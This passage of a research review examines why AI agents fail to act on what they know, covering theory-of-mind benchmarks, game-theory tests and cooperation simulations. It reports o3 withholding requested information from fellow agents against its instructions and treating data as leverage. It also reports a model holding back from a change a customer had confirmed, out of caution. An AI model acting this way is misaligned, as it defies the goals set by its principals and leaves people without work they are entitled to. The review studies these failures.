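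| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

R fell by about 43%, meaning that the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better after reasoning. But those beliefs became less precise. In situations left out of their training, the probes placed the model in exactly the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and their accuracy on the key and the door fell from 100% to just under 90%. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on its beliefs rather than perceive the maze.

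The rise in I may mean that the probes could no longer read some information, not that the model had lost track of it, since the model could see the whole maze. R depends on the accuracy of the inferred values, which predicted just 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after in situations left out of the fitting. With four possible moves, guessing would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so part of the fall in R may come from a better fit to the later choices. However, R fell in all three subsets of the data they examined, including the situations not used to train the probes.

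Some of their other evidence does not depend on inferred values. In three cases the model walked into a wall, even though when asked separately it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose.

They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, each time making it choose a move and answer six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, after six changes on average. Of 682 such changes, only 14 coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed right. So most changes of move did not come from the model noticing a mistake about the walls, key or door.

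To find out what drives the choice, the team edited the model's reasoning. They gave the model one maze position with the beginning of its reasoning from another position, where it had made a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the move that matched the actual position. The transplanted text also describes the wrong position, so a false belief about the position may partly explain this result. Adding a single sentence gives cleaner evidence. When the sentence stated that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% committed to its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% committed. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

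Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues worked on the last twelve or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning, where they could read fairly well how settled the model's decision was. Pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a push in a random direction. Replacing the activations across the whole stretch with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The results show that being able to read information from part of a network doesn't guarantee that editing that part will change the network's behaviour. They don't show that the model ignores the information, because the edits covered only some layers and methods.

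The study covers one model in one maze, with no partner and with walls that stay fixed whatever the model does. To measure R in the machine game, a researcher would need to estimate how the agent expects its partner to respond. The values would also have to account for future rounds, whereas the maze study valued each move by the position it immediately led to.

### An earlier experiment on knowing and doing

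Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had already tried to count how often a model works out what to do and then does something else. In their task, a standard one in decision research, the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own unknown average, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

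A well-known rule for this is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The agent gives each button a score and always presses the button with the highest score. In the version in the paper's sample response, the score is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The bonus is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for buttons with none.

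The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses. A calculation counted as correct if it put the right button on top, even when the arithmetic was off. They called an action optimal if it followed the rule, and greedy if it was the best-scoring button among those already tried but not the best overall. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, the conference version of the paper, break down all the decisions:

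| | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model usually calculated the right scores but usually did not follow them. When its calculation was correct, about 64% of its decisions were greedy and 24% were optimal. The paper is inconsistent about how often the calculation was correct. Its main text gives 87%, an appendix to the 2025 version gives 89%, and the top row of the table adds up to about 90%.

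Whether the model "knew" what to do is less clear than it appears from the numbers. In the sample response, the model correctly gives the untried buttons an infinite score. It then writes that the green button has the highest score, at 1.47, and presses green. The scores are right but the conclusion is false, so in this example at least, the error is in the model's reasoning, not in the step from reasoning to action.

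Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. After training, both lost less reward relative to the best button. The 2-billion-parameter model tried about 40% of the buttons in ten-button games before training, and training raised that by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons during training helped further. But they did not repeat the knowing-doing test on a trained model, so their claim that training narrows the gap rests on better play, which can come from exploring more even if the model follows its own calculations no more reliably. When they made the untrained 27-billion-parameter model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB, which suggests that a lack of exploration was a large part of its problem.

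*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a more direct comparison on a similar task with three buttons. After a correct calculation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, chose the right button 41.6% of the time. PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read scientific papers efficiently, did so 50.3% of the time. Choosing at random would give 33%. The models calculated correctly in only 13.7% and 16.5% of cases, so most of their failures began with a wrong calculation.

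### Newer models

These models are small and weak by current standards. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested seventeen fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing reasoning, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons first. They used 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, coding and other tasks. For each situation, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts the agent could see, such as whether its last action had worked.

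In the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had every fact right. A system that rarely misreads anything will make most of its errors after reading correctly, so a high percentage here doesn't by itself show a large gap between knowing and doing. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 85%, had every fact right in 94% of situations. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of those, compared with 29.9% of the situations where it had misread something.

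Li and colleagues replayed those choices marked wrong in three simulated environments and found that many were as good as the listed answers. This was true of 34%, 64% and 96% of the errors GPT-6.1 Sol made after reading correctly, depending on the environment.

In customer service, the model's "errors" look more like a difference in values. In 16.7% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol replied to the customer when the expected action was typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for caution. The model had not misunderstood the situation, though a company might or might not want such caution.

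To isolate the decision step, they built 1,200 situations in which a short list of rules and four facts fully determine the right action. The systems had to find the facts in a history that also contained distractions. The results for three of them were:

| System | Correct from the full history | Correct from the facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| JEV (commercial, fast) | 79.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight, reasoning off) | 79.7% | 99.4% |
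| GPT-6.1 Sol (reasoning) | 92.8% | 100% |

JEV could read the facts and could apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. It had all four facts right in nearly all its errors, which makes them decision failures in the strict sense. It sometimes skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, or acted on something true but irrelevant. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the question raised its score to 96.8%. The same change did almost nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol, because most of its errors were misreadings, and it had all four facts right in only 26 of 86. Together with the fall in R in the maze, these results suggest that written reasoning corrects much of what goes wrong in the decision step, though some fast systems also did well without it.

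Correct facts helped less in the simulated households, which have no list of rules for working out what follows from the facts. Giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised accuracy by 16.3. Similarly, Ana could know that Ben needs ten litres and that the tank holds four, but never form the goal of buying petrol.

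The same study offers some evidence that an agent can act correctly without knowing all the facts. In 300 coding situations, JEV always chose the correct next action but answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly, though some of those facts may not have mattered to the choice. Changing the rules is a stronger test of whether an agent acts out of habit. When Li and colleagues edited a stated policy, systems read the edit correctly but acted on it in only 22–72% of cases.

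None of the factual questions asked how another party would respond to the agent's action. Wrong beliefs may be more common when that response matters. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds that correct beliefs about an opponent generally go with better actions in repeated games. But in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the copier's strategy, the model ended its reasoning with a wrong belief about its opponent.

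Li and colleagues also give a rule for when a wrong action after correct answers points to the decision step. At least one action must be right in every situation consistent with those answers. In the machine game, correct answers about the payoff table don't meet this requirement, because they leave open which partner the agent faces. The tester also has to ask what the partner will do after a heavy round.

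## What do correct words about other agents show?

An agent may answer perfectly when a tester asks what its partner will do after a heavy round. From a person, that would be good evidence of understanding. School exams rely on the same inference, since they use a few answers to judge how well a student can use a whole subject. The inference is less safe for a language model, which may fail in ways that no person does.

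### Why a definition is usually enough for people

Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus wrongly, write incorrect ones and reject correct ones. The mistake turns up in every task, so one question can expose it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) build their argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* on this regularity. They treat a way of understanding a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string, such as a proposed definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct function is f*, and people hold only a few of the countless incorrect ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must hold f*. For the concept of a haiku, asking for a definition may be a keystone by itself.

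Keystones also work for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong f, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person giving that combination of answers.

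### The potemkin rate

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common this is by testing seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Some of these concepts, such as a best response, matter directly for interdependence.

The models first had to define each concept, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to use the concept by classifying examples, generating an example under set constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. To generate an example of a best response, a model might have to invent a game in which a particular action is the best reply to a stated mix of moves.

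The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so the team doubled the error rate on that task so that guessing would give a potemkin rate of 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

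*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. The doubled figure of 0.55 means that the models were a little over halfway from perfect answers to guessing, but a reader could easily think that they got most of the classifications wrong.

The same post's more serious objection is that people can also define things they can't apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that academic exams don't always reflect students' true abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding classification questions to the keystone. Models that passed the longer test were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. To show that the tasks aren't simply too hard, the team gives examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make.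 But they give no scores for people on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the potemkin rate is peculiar to models. Some of the labels are also debatable. For psychological biases, the right answer was whatever most of three psychologists thought about a Reddit post.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by comparing each model only with itself. The model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then classifies it as one or the other in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 had potemkin rates of 0.39 to 0.52, so a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

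A good definition of outcome dependence is little evidence that an agent could recognize a case of it, so it is better to ask the agent about a particular case.

### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ask about particular cases. They wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and kept only those that three human checkers had all approved. One begins, "The can of Pringles has moldy chips in it." In the next sentence, Mary takes the can to a supermarket cashier. Three questions follow:

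- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgement: Mary paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Gu and colleagues call the mental-state question a test of explicit theory of mind, and the other two tests of applied theory of mind. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the model has to work out for itself that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Here are some of the results for their 21 models:

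| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question, so a score of 10% means that the model is consistently wrong. Most likely, it treats the character as if she had the same information as the model. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and its written reasoning included the assumption that the neighbour might know or suspect what was in the box. An agent in charge of the shared car could make the same mistake by correctly saying that Ben hasn't seen the fuel gauge, then predicting that he will leave early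 to buy petrol.

A weakness of the test is that the main character never knows the crucial fact, so the right answers are always "not aware", the uninformed action and "reasonable". A model that always said "not aware" would score 100% on mental states. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8% on that question, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.8%. A bias towards negative answers could also explain some of the low scores on judgement, but not the low scores on behaviour, because both options there are actions.

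The judgement question is also ambiguous about whose knowledge counts. Buying mouldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows, but not given what the reader knows.

### Missing capacity or unused competence?

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested three models on the same stories. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised the mental state in 99.4% of items but predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. Both teams found a large gap, but its size evidently depends on how the test is run.

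A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had already found a similar effect in larger models. Repeating the mental-state question and the model's own answer in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67.0% to 96.9% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Telling the models to think step by step raised their scores less, to 77.2% and 62.8% respectively.

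Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", or it may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it reliably. A model that lacks the reasoning needs better training, while one that doesn't reliably apply what it knows may only need a better prompt.

The improvement with a reminder seems to suggest that the model has the ability but doesn't use it, though it doesn't settle the question. The reminder picks out the one fact in the story that matters, and a model that never picks out that fact unaided may lack exactly the ability in question. The reminder may also allow a shortcut, because once a line states that Mary is unaware of the mould, a system could reject "report the mould" just by checking whether the sentences fit together.

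Saxena and colleagues also helped the models by giving them answered questions about similar stories, either in the prompt or through brief training. But all the right answers in these stories follow one pattern, so a model might learn that pattern instead of using a skill it already had. When Llama got answered questions in its prompt, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% while its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A general improvement in using beliefs should have raised both scores.

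A failure to improve also doesn't prove that the capacity is missing. On another test, brief training on answered questions left Qwen2.5-7B's score at 40.5%, but putting the same questions and answers in its prompt raised it to 60.4%. The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from a test about mental states that change over time. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a correct table of those states, but the models still answered only 14.5% to 42.2% of the questions correctly. The models therefore lacked something besides correct beliefs about those states, though a different prompt might have raised their scores.

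Research on a different task suggests that the model may also prefer to do something else. *DistressBench* (2026) tested replies to people in crisis. When a model's reply left out something it should have included, the researchers showed the model that reply next to one that included the missing element, and asked which was better to send. The models mostly preferred their own reply, including in 92.8% of pairs matched for length. Yet for most of the standards they had failed, they could tell which reply met the standard once they were told what it was. This may partly be because they liked their own wording. But we would also expect this result if the models' values differed from those of the people who wrote the standards, and neither of the readings that Saxena and colleagues consider allows for that.

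### Predicting a partner and responding to one

A model that answers all three questions about Mary correctly has described her but hasn't had to decide whether to warn her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, including by working out their beliefs or emotions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. Predicting what Mary will do is literal theory of mind, so SimpleToM's applied questions don't test the functional kind.

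Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, which here is how much less the agent earned than it would have with the best response to its partner. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that plays at random has an average regret of 1 per round. They also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated the regret if the models had played the best reply to each prediction. "Simple program" refers to a short conventional program that learns by trial and error.

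| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. Early in their work, Riemer and colleagues had seen models choose each of the three moves about equally often. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and one could defend it because no opponent can exploit it. They reply that the equilibrium strategy protects against the worst possible partner, but in practice agents often meet people and programs that play far from perfectly. Against a partner that plays rock 100 times, the strategy gives up nearly all the available points.

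Generosity doesn't fully explain the losses either. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different options, but both do better if they choose the same one. Mixtral correctly predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves, and matching them would have helped both players. It still lost about 2.06 points per round, compared with 0.22 if it had acted on its predictions.

In rock, paper, scissors, reminders helped less than they did with Mary. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.643 when given its own predictions before each move. Llama-3 70B, a later model, had a regret of 0.238 even when told the partner's actual next move, and 0.153 when also urged to maximise its reward. The simple program did better than that without being told anything. In these cases the prompt included the relevant belief, so the model must have failed to work out or choose the right reply.

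DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, a small reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against the unchanging partner but predicted only 63.7% of that partner's moves. It played poorly against a copier-like partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.789 per round. Following its predictions would have reduced that regret to 0.945.

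Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a person only wants a forecast and will make the decision themselves, but an agent that acts on its own needs more.

### A harder test of prediction

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "literal" and "functional" but tests something slightly different. It draws on extracts from real conversations in counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In its literal task, a model reads an extract and picks the correct description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In its functional task, the model gets a list of those mental states instead of the conversation and picks which of four continuations fits. Guessing would get 25% on either task.

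These are the results for four of the 14 models, with ranges across the three types of conversation:

| Model | Identifying mental states | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |

Gemini 3 Pro's scores show that a language model need not have the gap. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer among the strongest models, so these scores may be a poor guide to the best models of October 2026.

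A model that understood nothing should get about 25%, and the other models scored lower, so something about the wrong continuations must have made the other models choose them. GPT-4o wrote these continuations, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. When they replaced the wrong continuations with ones from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to between 62% and 95%, but then the topic alone could reveal the answer.

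The task is at least solvable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 questions in a sample right. Gemini 3 Pro and a co-author with expertise in analysing dialogue each got 16. But the sample was small, and the team had already discarded nearly half of the forecasting questions, largely because the people checking them disagreed.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the answers by replacing the mental states with contradictory ones, which made "none of the above" the right choice. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80–95% of the time. But Mistral 24B, which had scored 5–8% on the original task, chose it 97–99% of the time, so a model may be able to pass just by being ready to reject every option. Gemini's written reasoning gives better evidence. When the team gave it to Mistral 24B with mentions of the answer options masked, Mistral's score on counselling dialogues rose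 from 5.9% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. However, Gemini's masked reasoning still showed how it had eliminated the wrong options, so Mistral may have adopted its conclusion without following the argument.

Both DialToM tasks measure what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, because the model never has to respond to anyone. DialToM also shows that prediction involves separate abilities, since a model can be very good at identifying what someone thinks but bad at working out what they will do next.

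### What a report test can establish

An agent's wrong answer about a dependency can be more informative than a right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents would act on a certain dependency, and that 98% of those agents answer a question about it correctly, compared with 90% of the rest. Because nearly every agent answers correctly, a right answer raises the chance that an agent will act on the dependency from 50% to only 52%, while a wrong answer lowers it to about 17%.

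The wrong answer is informative only if the agent understood the question. If one in ten agents in each group answers wrongly because it misread the question, a wrong answer lowers the chance only to 38%. The tester should check that the agent can answer an easy question in the same format. Varying the right answer also helps. If Ben has looked at the gauge in half of the stories about the car, an agent that always says "he doesn't know" scores 50%.

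An agent's wrong answer about its partner does not prove how the agent will act. The distilled DeepSeek model would have failed many questions about its partner's next move while playing almost perfectly.

Asking the question can also change the behaviour the tester wants to observe. If a reminder can more than double Llama's score on what Mary will do, then asking an agent about Ben's trip on Sunday evening may itself prompt it to buy petrol. The tester should ask after the agent has acted, or ask a fresh copy that doesn't have to make the decision.

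## Does an agent adjust to the partner it has?

One way to test whether an agent takes its partner into account is to change its partner. The task and the wording of the instructions stay the same, so only the partner can explain a change in the agent's behavior. In the machine game, this distinguishes a selfish agent with a good model of its partner from an agent that goes light out of habit. The selfish agent goes heavy much sooner against the always-light partner than against the copier.

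### What makes the comparison fair

The tester has to decide in advance which change would be right. A selfish agent that went heavy against the copier and light against the always-light partner would be adjusting in the wrong direction. The right change also depends on how much the agent cares about its partner's points, so the instructions need to specify its goal.

Language models also vary from one run to the next. If an agent goes heavy in three rounds out of ten against one partner and in five out of ten against the other, the difference may be chance. The tester should run many games against each partner and check that the difference between partners is larger than the difference between two batches of games against the same partner.

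The agent also needs some way to tell its partners apart. If it has only ever gone light, the copier and the always-light partner look identical to it. It can't tell which one it has unless it tries a heavy round or sees a record of earlier games.

Scripted partners suit this test best, because the tester knows how they will respond and can work out the best reply. When two copies of one model play each other, both may be adjusting at once, and either could have caused a poor result.

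### Taking up a partner's offer

Biswas and colleagues used a scripted partner in Overcooked, the soup-cooking game. Alongside the score, they counted constructive interdependencies. To identify these, they describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which it makes true. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the earlier action's effects supply preconditions of the later one:

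add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action).

Here is how the definition applies to one onion:

1. Player A puts an onion on the counter. The effect is that there is an onion on the counter.
2. Player B picks it up, which is possible only if there is an onion on the counter. The two actions therefore form an interdependence, with A as the giver and B as the receiver.
3. B puts the onion in the pot, and it ends up in a soup that the team serves. This makes the interdependence "goal-reaching".
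4. A never gets the onion back in the same state, and B had not held it in that state before. This makes the interdependence "non-looping".

An interdependence is constructive if it is both goal-reaching and non-looping. If B put the onion back and A picked it up again, the interdependence would be looping. If B carried the onion around until time ran out, the interdependence would not be goal-reaching.

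The definition doesn't require B to have needed A's help. If B was standing next to a box full of onions, removing A's action would have changed little. The count also depends on how the tester describes the world. In a search-and-rescue example, a nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free up space, then takes it back to treat a victim. The exchange is useful but counts as a loop. Biswas and colleagues fix this by adding a label to the kit's state showing that the nurse passed it on temporarily.

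They tested four agents, named after the training methods COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. These are neural networks trained to play this game with unfamiliar partners. They are not language models, so nobody can ask them what they think their partner is doing. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, the scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. The agents also played in the same kitchen with copies of themselves:

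| Agent | Reward with its copy | Reward with scripted partner | Constructive interdependencies with scripted partner | Offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 36 | 0.60 | 88.88% |
| MEP | 100 | 43.33 | 0.83 | 75.55% |
| HSP | 120 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If both players had followed the scripted strategy, there would have been 4.425 constructive interdependencies with COLE and 6.59 with MEP. The paper's table gives this maximum as 0 for HSP and FCP, which makes little sense if both players follow a strategy of passing onions. The paper also gives MEP's actual figure as 1.83 in the text but 0.83 in the table.

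Some loss of reward is expected because the scripted partner only supplies onions, leaving the agent to cook and serve. But HSP and FCP earned nothing, even though one player can do the whole job in that kitchen. Their way of playing stopped working when the partner changed, perhaps because the partner got in the way.

Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with people. The final study had 31 participants, though the paper sometimes gives 36, which includes 5 from a pilot. Participants played in the optional kitchen and in one where neither player could finish a soup alone. The agents failed to take up 70–98% of people's offers in the optional kitchen and 37–41% in the other, so they could use a partner's onions when they had no alternative.

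Across the human-agent teams, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where the kitchen required cooperation and only 0.19 where it didn't. The high correlation is unsurprising, since players who can't make soup without passing things to each other will pass more things when they make more soup. The low correlation is more useful to a tester, because it means a team's score is a weak indicator of cooperation when cooperation is optional. With human partners where cooperation was optional, COLE scored an average of 76.21 with just 1.89 constructive interdependencies.

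The refusal rates may overstate how unresponsive the agents were. Biswas and colleagues count putting an onion on the counter as an offer because the other player could pick it up, but a person might put one down just to free their hands. Participants thought the agents were mildly responsive, giving an average rating of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. Either many of the "offers" were not meant as offers, or participants thought the agents were cooperating when they weren't.

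In a preliminary experiment, the team trained agents with an extra reward for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more by this measure, and their task reward stayed about the same. However, an agent rewarded for passing onions might pass them to anyone. To show that it had learned to adjust, a tester would have to pair it with a partner who prefers to work alone and see whether it stops passing them.

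### Helping when it costs nothing

An agent might have a good reason to ignore an onion, such as having another one closer to hand. Failing to help is harder to excuse when the agent has been asked, loses nothing by helping and has instructions to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested language models in this situation.

In their simulation, ten agents running the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes, and it keeps a copy of anything it sends. An agent earns $10,000 for each completed task it submits, but all the agents are instructed to maximise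 the revenue of the whole system.

The best policy is simple. An agent asks for everything it needs, sends everything others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

A low total may mean that agents don't send information, or that they don't ask for it or submit their work. To separate these possibilities, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents only had to send information and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. These are the results as percentages of the 204 tasks:

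| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

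When software answered the requests, o3 did nearly as well as possible, so it knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests instead, o3 did as badly as before. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 understood the task but failed to cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, doing well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself.

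Refusing even a minority of requests can greatly reduce how many tasks get completed, because a task is worthless until all four pieces arrive. When requests were automated, o3 answered 61.7% of them. If each piece independently has a 61.7% chance of arriving, all four arrive together only about 14% of the time, although an agent can ask again in later rounds.

The agents also wrote private notes about their plans. Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not require trading. Searching for set phrases is crude, since a model can write about "leveraging" its data without meaning to bargain with it.

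An agent described as "unwilling" may not value the group's revenue, or may value it but not work out what this requires. Two further experiments suggest that both explanations apply to o3. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised its total from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that its own earnings affected its choices. Spelling out the best policy, without changing anyone's earnings, raised the total from 34 to 63. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have had no reason to change, unless it also valued following explicit instructions.

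The label "unwilling" fits o3-mini less well. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of requests, and its groups completed half of the possible tasks. That fell to 17.2% when requests were automated, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained phrases about withholding. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have had too much to process. They also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, compared with 95.4% without automation. Failing to submit these tasks isn't a refusal to help another agent. With automated requests, o3 and GPT-5-mini likewise submitted only 42.6% and 70.5% of such tasks. This condition therefore doesn't isolate willingness as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues claim.

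They also didn't run the partner test that would be most informative about o3. In another of its notes, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything. If all ten agents do this, nobody gets anything, but an agent with the same plan might cooperate normally with partners who send first. Automating the answers doesn't test this, because the software also sends on o3's behalf. A tester could instead put one o3 agent among nine scripted ones that always help. If o3 still withheld information, it would not be reacting to other agents' withholding.

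The inversion in the paper's title comes mainly from comparisons such as o3 with the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, the number of tasks completed had a correlation of 0.16 with a popular ranking of general ability. Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and all eight date from 2025.

### Telling partners what they need to know

In the last experiment, everyone could ask what others needed, but an agent often has to notice this without being asked. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 300 tasks in a simulated household. Most tasks involve two or three agents, which can't enter every room, know different things and can send only a few messages.

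In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet it is but is not allowed to enter the kitchen where it stands. Agent 1 knows where the frame is, and agent 2 can carry it. Agent 0 starts on other jobs without telling anyone which cabinet to use. On turn 5, agent 1 guesses and sends agent 2 to the wrong one. Agent 0 names the right cabinet on turn 16, when the episode is almost over and agent 2 has no messages left.

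Juneja and colleagues score each task in two ways. The action test checks whether the household ends up in the required physical state. For the report test, they ask each agent at the end about what another agent knows, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in. They call these functional and literal theory of mind, following Riemer and colleagues. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, attempted each task three times. On a hard set of tasks, no model completed any of them in all three attempts, but on average the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly.

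These two figures measure different things. The 0.0% counts only tasks completed three times out of three, while the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. Averaging the published scores over all seven models allows a fairer comparison:

| | Action, single attempt | Belief questions, single attempt | Action, all three attempts | Belief questions, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
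| Hard tasks | 5.2% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |

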